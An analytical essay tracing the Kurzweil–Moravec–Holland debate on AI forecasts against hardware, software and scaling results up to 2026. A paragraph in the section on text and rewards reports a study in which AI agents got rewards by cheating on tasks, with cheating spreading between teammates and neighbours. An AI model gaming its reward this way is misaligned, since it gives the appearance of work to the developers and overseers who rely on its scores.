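A computer can imitate a neuron without a thousand wires on every gate by storing the list of connections in memory and working through them one at a time. This takes computing power, but Kurzweil had already included a thousand connections per neuron in his estimate. Fan-out is therefore a weak objection to the hardware forecast, but a better reason to doubt that engineers can predict how a brain-like network behaves from their experience with ordinary circuits.

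Holland again said that the field needed a theory comparable to Maxwell's. Kurzweil believed he had a theory good enough for forecasting, but it was about technological progress, not intelligence. He compared technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, yet the laws of thermodynamics describe the gas as a whole very well. Similarly, he thought the overall power of information technology could be predicted, even though the fate of a single project could not.

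His 2001 essay includes a simple model of this. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. With constants a and b, his assumptions are:

V = a × W

rate of growth of W = b × V

In Kurzweil's model, better knowledge leads to better computers, which help engineers learn more. Knowledge (W) therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which is exponential growth. Kurzweil then assumed that spending on computing also grows exponentially, so the growth rate itself keeps rising.

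The model has no term for software or intelligence, so even if it is correct, it only gives a date for the hardware, the part of the forecast Holland disputed least. The second assumption is also doubtful, because engineers with computers twice as powerful don't necessarily learn twice as fast. The comparison with a gas is weaker than it looks, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the mechanics of its molecules, but nobody has a similar derivation for research projects.

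Kurzweil answered several objections by estimating how long they would delay his forecast. He calculated that if neurons proved a thousand times more complicated than he assumed, computers would match the brain about nine years later, and that a factor of a million would delay this by 17 years. But there is no similar way to calculate the delay if matching the brain requires a method that nobody has found.

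### Holland's interview in 2006

Holland criticised brain downloading directly in May 2006, in Husbands's *An Interview with John Holland*. He said he became very cautious when people claimed they would use evolution and download human brains into computers within twenty years. He thought this at least as far-fetched as some early claims about artificial intelligence: "There are many rungs to that ladder and each of them looks pretty shaky!"

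He named nobody, and the description fits Kurzweil only in part. Kurzweil expected downloading, but he had written in 2005 that he did not expect the full range of human skills to emerge from a massive genetic algorithm. He also rejected programming intelligence as a huge set of rules, and Holland agreed. Holland told Husbands that typing a long list of what people know into a computer would get nowhere near real intelligence.

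They disagreed more about how closely to follow biology. Holland thought trying to reverse engineer it was a mistake, and wanted to work at a more abstract level. He favoured agent-based models, in which many simple simulated agents interact and learn. He also praised Copycat, a program by Mitchell and Hofstadter that makes analogies between strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, for example, it tries to work out how ijk should change. Neither Holland's approach nor Kurzweil's had produced anything close to human-level AI by then.

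Holland had once been an optimist himself. In the early 1950s he worked at night at IBM on neural networks, while Arthur Samuel worked on a program that learned to play checkers. Holland believed that extending Samuel's approach to other games would bring tremendous advances within a decade or two. Half a century later, he was surprised that computers weren't much better at recognising patterns or translating languages. He thought researchers' lack of interest in learning had held the field back. Having been wrong in his own forecast may have made him more suspicious of other people's.

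Holland and Kurzweil used computer chess as evidence for different conclusions. Kurzweil wrote that in 2002 the program Deep Fritz, running on eight personal computers, had played as well as IBM's Deep Blue had in 1997, and he attributed this to better pattern recognition. Holland complained that Deep Blue used no pattern recognition and that there was still no decent Go program. These statements are compatible because they concern different programs. Both men thought pattern recognition was essential, but Kurzweil was more impressed by the progress so far.

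At Stanford, Holland had used Go to show that faster computers can't make exhaustive search practical. In the interview, he added that he thought such problems would need something roughly like the human ability to recognise patterns and learn from them. This is less demanding than requiring a theory like Maxwell's. A program could meet the requirement by learning from a large number of games, even if its programmers could not explain how it chose its moves.

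Holland died on 9 August 2015. At that time no program had beaten a professional Go player on the full board without a handicap.

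## What happened to hardware, software and theory by 2026

### The thousand-dollar computer

Moravec's hardware forecast came true roughly on time, and Kurzweil's did not. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the GeForce RTX 5090, at a list price of $1,999. Graphics cards do many simple calculations at once, which suits the neural networks behind current AI, and they work faster when each number takes up fewer bits. Dividing the card's rated speed by its price gives:

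| Size of each number | Calculations a second for $1,000 | Compared with Moravec's brain estimate | Compared with Kurzweil's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 52 trillion | half | 1/380 |
| 16 bits | 105 trillion | equal | 1/190 |
| 4 bits | 840 trillion | 8 times | 1/24 |

These figures make the card look slightly better than it is, because they leave out the computer it needs and shops often charged more than the list price. But Moravec had only said the 2020s, and the decade still has some years left.

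Kurzweil expected hardware to reach his much higher figure around 2020. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, doubling every 20 months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a slower rate of 1.3-fold a year. If growth continues from the 16-bit figure, a $1,000 machine would reach Kurzweil's estimate in about 2038 at the faster rate and 2045 at the slower one.

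Kurzweil had already lowered his forecast by 2005. In 1999 he expected $1,000 to buy a thousand brains' worth of computing in 2029, or 2 × 10^19 calculations a second. In his 2005 book he expected it to buy about 10^17 in the early 2030s, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. The later figure is 200 times lower. In a March 2025 talk, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that computing per dollar had improved 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is 56 doublings in 86 years, or one every 18 months, but his forecast for the 2020s needed one every eleven months.

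Cheap computers turned out not to matter very much, because companies built AI on expensive ones. Investment in computing hardware grew about 2.5 times a year over the past decade, much faster than the hardware improved. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs probably now exceed 10^26 calculations. A computer with the power of Moravec's brain would need this long to do them:

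10^26 ÷ 10^14 a second = 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years

With Kurzweil's estimate, it would take about 160 years. Finding the program therefore took far more computing than the comparison with a working brain suggested. Moravec was right that AI depended heavily on hardware, but the year a cheap machine matched a brain was a poor predictor of when the software would arrive.

### AlphaGo

In October 2015, two months after Holland's death, a program called AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. The Google company DeepMind had built it in several steps:

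- DeepMind trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from strong players' games. Given a position, it had to predict the player's next move, and it eventually got 57% of them right.
- The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted it to favour moves that led to wins.
- A second network learned from these games to estimate who was winning in a given position.
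- During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead. It used the first network to choose which moves to explore, and the second, together with fast simulated games, to judge where they led.

AlphaGo could therefore skip most of the roughly 250 legal moves on each turn. Against Fan Hui, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did in its chess match against Garry Kasparov.

AlphaGo's learned pattern recognition is very close to what Holland had asked for in 2006. Its success also vindicated his early faith in Samuel's checkers program, which learned to judge positions better partly by playing against itself. But that approach took about sixty years to succeed at Go, not the decade or two he had expected, and for most of that time no computer could have trained AlphaGo's networks. Moravec could fairly cite this as a good idea that had to wait for hardware.

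Kurzweil gave more of the credit to mathematics. In Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, a panel discussion from late 2016, he said researchers had been stuck at networks of three or four layers because information bunched up as it passed from one layer to the next. Geoffrey Hinton and others solved the problem, which allowed networks to have any number of layers. Kurzweil said the winning Go program had 100, although its move-predicting network actually had 13. His explanation supports Holland's side, since it means a missing method had held the field back.

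Kurzweil also recalled visiting Frank Rosenblatt in 1962. Rosenblatt had invented the perceptron, an early neural network, and told him that feeding one perceptron's output into another would make the system more capable. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without trying it. Holland agreed with Kurzweil on this piece of history. He told Husbands that AI would have done better if Rosenblatt's work had had more impact.

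DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, showed that better software could still bring large gains. It learned without any human games, playing itself 4.9 million times in three days, and then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. It played on four of Google's specialised chips, while the earlier version had used 48.

### How fast software improved

Holland and Kurzweil had argued about software with hardly any measurements. Since 2020, researchers have produced many, usually of the computing needed to train a program to a fixed standard. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, a network that had transformed image recognition in 2012, as the standard. By 2019, the best methods could match it with a 44th of the computing. The computing required had halved every 16 months, while Moore's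 law, at two years per doubling, would have given an elevenfold gain over the same period.

Language models, which learn to predict text, seem to have improved faster. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months).

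Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, covered a wider range of abilities. They combined 38 tests into one capability score for 179 models, and assumed that

capability = k × log(training computing) + b

where b stands for the quality of the software. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, which gave 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of

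e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which comes from only three families of four models each. Depending on the family, the estimated improvement ranges from none to 50 times a year. Other estimates vary just as widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives its estimate in the title, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times and a range of 2 to 50. It also concedes that the 2024 estimate might be up to nine times too fast, because that estimate assumed every laboratory had equally good software at any given time.

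All these studies analyze models that companies happened to build. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models with and without the period's main inventions. Most of the inventions saved less than half the computing. The big exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach a modest level of accuracy, and a 29th to reach a higher one.

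They extrapolated this pattern to the amount of computing notable models typically used in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012. Most of it came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. For small models the gain was perhaps 20 times, less than the 32 times Moore's law gives over ten years. The larger figure is uncertain because their own models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

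If they are right, much of what looks like software progress needed hardware progress to take effect. Small experiments may not reveal which ideas are good. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team found that the largest advances had needed a lot of computing to develop and test. This is good evidence for Moravec, who thought research moved at the pace of the researchers' machines.

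Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* In their data, software improvements shared across the industry cut the computing needed for a given test score by a factor of 7.5 in under two years. This mainly let small models do what only large ones had done before. Over the same period the computing behind the top model rose about 5,000-fold, and they attribute 80–90% of the top models' performance to computing.

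The 5,000-fold figure is probably too high, because the best early model in their data was a Meta model weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Ho and colleagues give software a much larger role. By their central estimate, capability rose by 0.55 points a year, and software would have raised it by about 0.3 points a year even with computing held fixed. They also found that progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024, which they link to reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before answering, which was a new method and also used more computing.

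| What the researchers held fixed | Time for the computing needed to halve |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 8 months |
| Combined score on 38 tests | 5 months |
| One test of knowledge and reasoning, 2023–2024 | 7 months |
| Small language models, at the gain Gundlach and colleagues found | 28 months |

Even the slowest of these is more than eight times as fast as Holland's doubling in 20 years. If he meant the efficiency of programs that learn, he was wrong. But he never gave a unit, and he was speaking in 2003 about software in general, most of which doesn't learn. A fall in the computation needed to recognise images is also weak evidence of how soon a program will do something new, which was his worry.

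A doubling time for software means little without a baseline, because the same models can have different, equally correct rates of progress against different baselines. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the progress of a hypothetical series of ever larger transformers with one later improvement added. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

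### Scaling laws and Holland's strong theory

Nobody supplied the theory of intelligence that Holland thought was necessary. Researchers did find regularities called scaling laws, which relate a model's error in predicting text to the computing used in training. In a simple form,

error = floor + A ÷ (computing)^α

where the floor is the error that no amount of computing removes, and researchers fit A and α to the results of past training runs. Gundlach and colleagues got an α of 0.093 for modern transformers. Ten times the computing then cuts the error above the floor by about 19%, and halving it takes about 1,700 times the computing.

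OpenAI used these curves to forecast GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. Such forecasts gave companies a reason to pay for very large training runs, much as Dennard's rules for shrinking transistors had given chip makers a reason to build the next factory.

But the constants change with the circumstances and have to be refitted, unlike Maxwell's equations, which engineers can use unchanged for every new antenna. Hoffmann and colleagues, using different text and dividing it into units differently, got an α of 0.154 in 2022. At that value, halving the error above the floor takes about 90 times the computing instead of 1,700. The earlier law of Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had the wrong exponents, partly because they had fitted it to small models, and it led developers to favour models that were too large for the amount of text they were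 trained on.

A scaling law also predicts a model's average error but not its abilities. It doesn't give the error at which a model starts proving theorems, or the year when a company will be able to afford the computing. It is closer to the fitted formulas that fusion designers used than to the strong theory Holland wanted, and he was never much impressed by curve fitting. Still, people got a long way with fitted curves, although Holland had said they wouldn't get very far without much better theory.

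### Text and rewards as fitness functions

Text prediction turned out to be a simple answer to Holland's worry about the fitness function. A language model reads part of a text and predicts what comes next, and the training program scores the prediction against the real continuation, so nobody has to define intelligence. Following the reasoning helps in predicting the last line of a proof or the next move in an argument, so a network trained to predict well picks up some ability to reason. Holland's argument had left open this possibility of selecting for something simpler that requires intelligence. The text that people had already written provided the rich environment he thought necessary.

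Developers then train the models further with rewards. People rate the answers, or a program checks whether a calculation is right or code runs. Setting up this scoring takes a lot of work. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for their models, and better data may account for most of the recent progress in software. Holland was right that the environment would be difficult to supply, but companies have been able to buy it.

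Models also learn to get the reward without doing the task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. So developers have found scores good enough to produce very capable systems, but they still struggle to write scores that reward only what they want.

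### Kurzweil's 2029 and Moravec's robots

Kurzweil has kept his 2029 forecast and made it stricter. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said a valid Turing test should last for hours and have a judge who knows what computers can and can't do. In October 2024 he described the 2029 machine as one that matches or beats any human at anything. Models already pass easier versions of the test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) found that after five-minute conversations, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a persona.

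By that standard, progress is very uneven. AI has proved major open theorems. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that month. The problem, which is related to P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Yet in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported that its best public model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The index measures how often an AI's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a professional's, so the model fell short on most of them. The best score had been 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) published *Remote Labor Index*.

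Experts polled in April and May 2026 were more cautious than Kurzweil. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century. The poll came before the autumn's results in mathematics. Because the question covered every such occupation, one very hard occupation would be enough to delay the date. Kurzweil's standard seems at least as demanding, because he includes everything people can do.

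If Kurzweil is right about 2029, it will be for different reasons than the ones he gave in 1999. The hardware he predicted was at least a decade late, and nobody has scanned a brain in the detail he wanted. Companies made up for the slower hardware by spending more, and they trained networks on text, an approach he had mentioned only briefly in 2001.

Moravec's timetable for robots has been much less accurate. He predicted that the first general-purpose household robots might arrive as early as 2010. Robot vacuum cleaners can now map rooms, but they and robot lawn mowers are still the only robots common in homes. In 2025 the Chinese company Roborock began selling a vacuum cleaner with an arm that can pick up a sock. That October the robot maker 1X took orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, and planned to have its staff operate the robot remotely for chores it hadn't yet learned.

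Household robots were delayed largely because engineers lacked software that could handle unfamiliar objects in an untidy room. They also lacked a supply of recorded movements comparable to the text that language models learn from. Moravec had asked for 1,000 MIPS to build a three-dimensional map, and ordinary phones passed that long ago, so computing power can't explain most of the delay. Holland's view fits household robots better than it fits anything else in the dispute.

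The abilities also arrived in a different order from the one Moravec predicted. He had put abstract reasoning in the last of his four generations of robots, but programs can now prove theorems, while no robot can reliably tidy a kitchen. He might have expected this, since he had observed in 1988 that it was easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

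### Hofstadter's change of mind

In 2008 Hofstadter still hoped the scenarios that had shocked him in 2000 were far off. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* quotes him as preferring a world where computers are "still very very stupid".

In 2023 Douglas Hofstadter told the podcaster Amy Jo Kim, in the interview *Doug Hofstadter*, that he had once expected it to take hundreds of years for anything to come even remotely close to a human mind. Then programs beat the best players at chess and Go, learned to translate, and began answering difficult questions in ordinary language. He called it traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing", and said he thought about it every day.

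Hofstadter changed his mind because of the results, and he had no new theory to explain them. He was astonished that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction, because his own books had argued that the self arises from loops. This is less of a contradiction than he made it sound. Signals pass one way through the network while it chooses a word, but the program then feeds that word back in before choosing the next, so the system as a whole contains a loop.

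Hofstadter also wondered whether the human mind was less complex than he had believed. He expected AI to overtake people soon, but he wavered between five years and twenty, and he admitted that he had no way of knowing.
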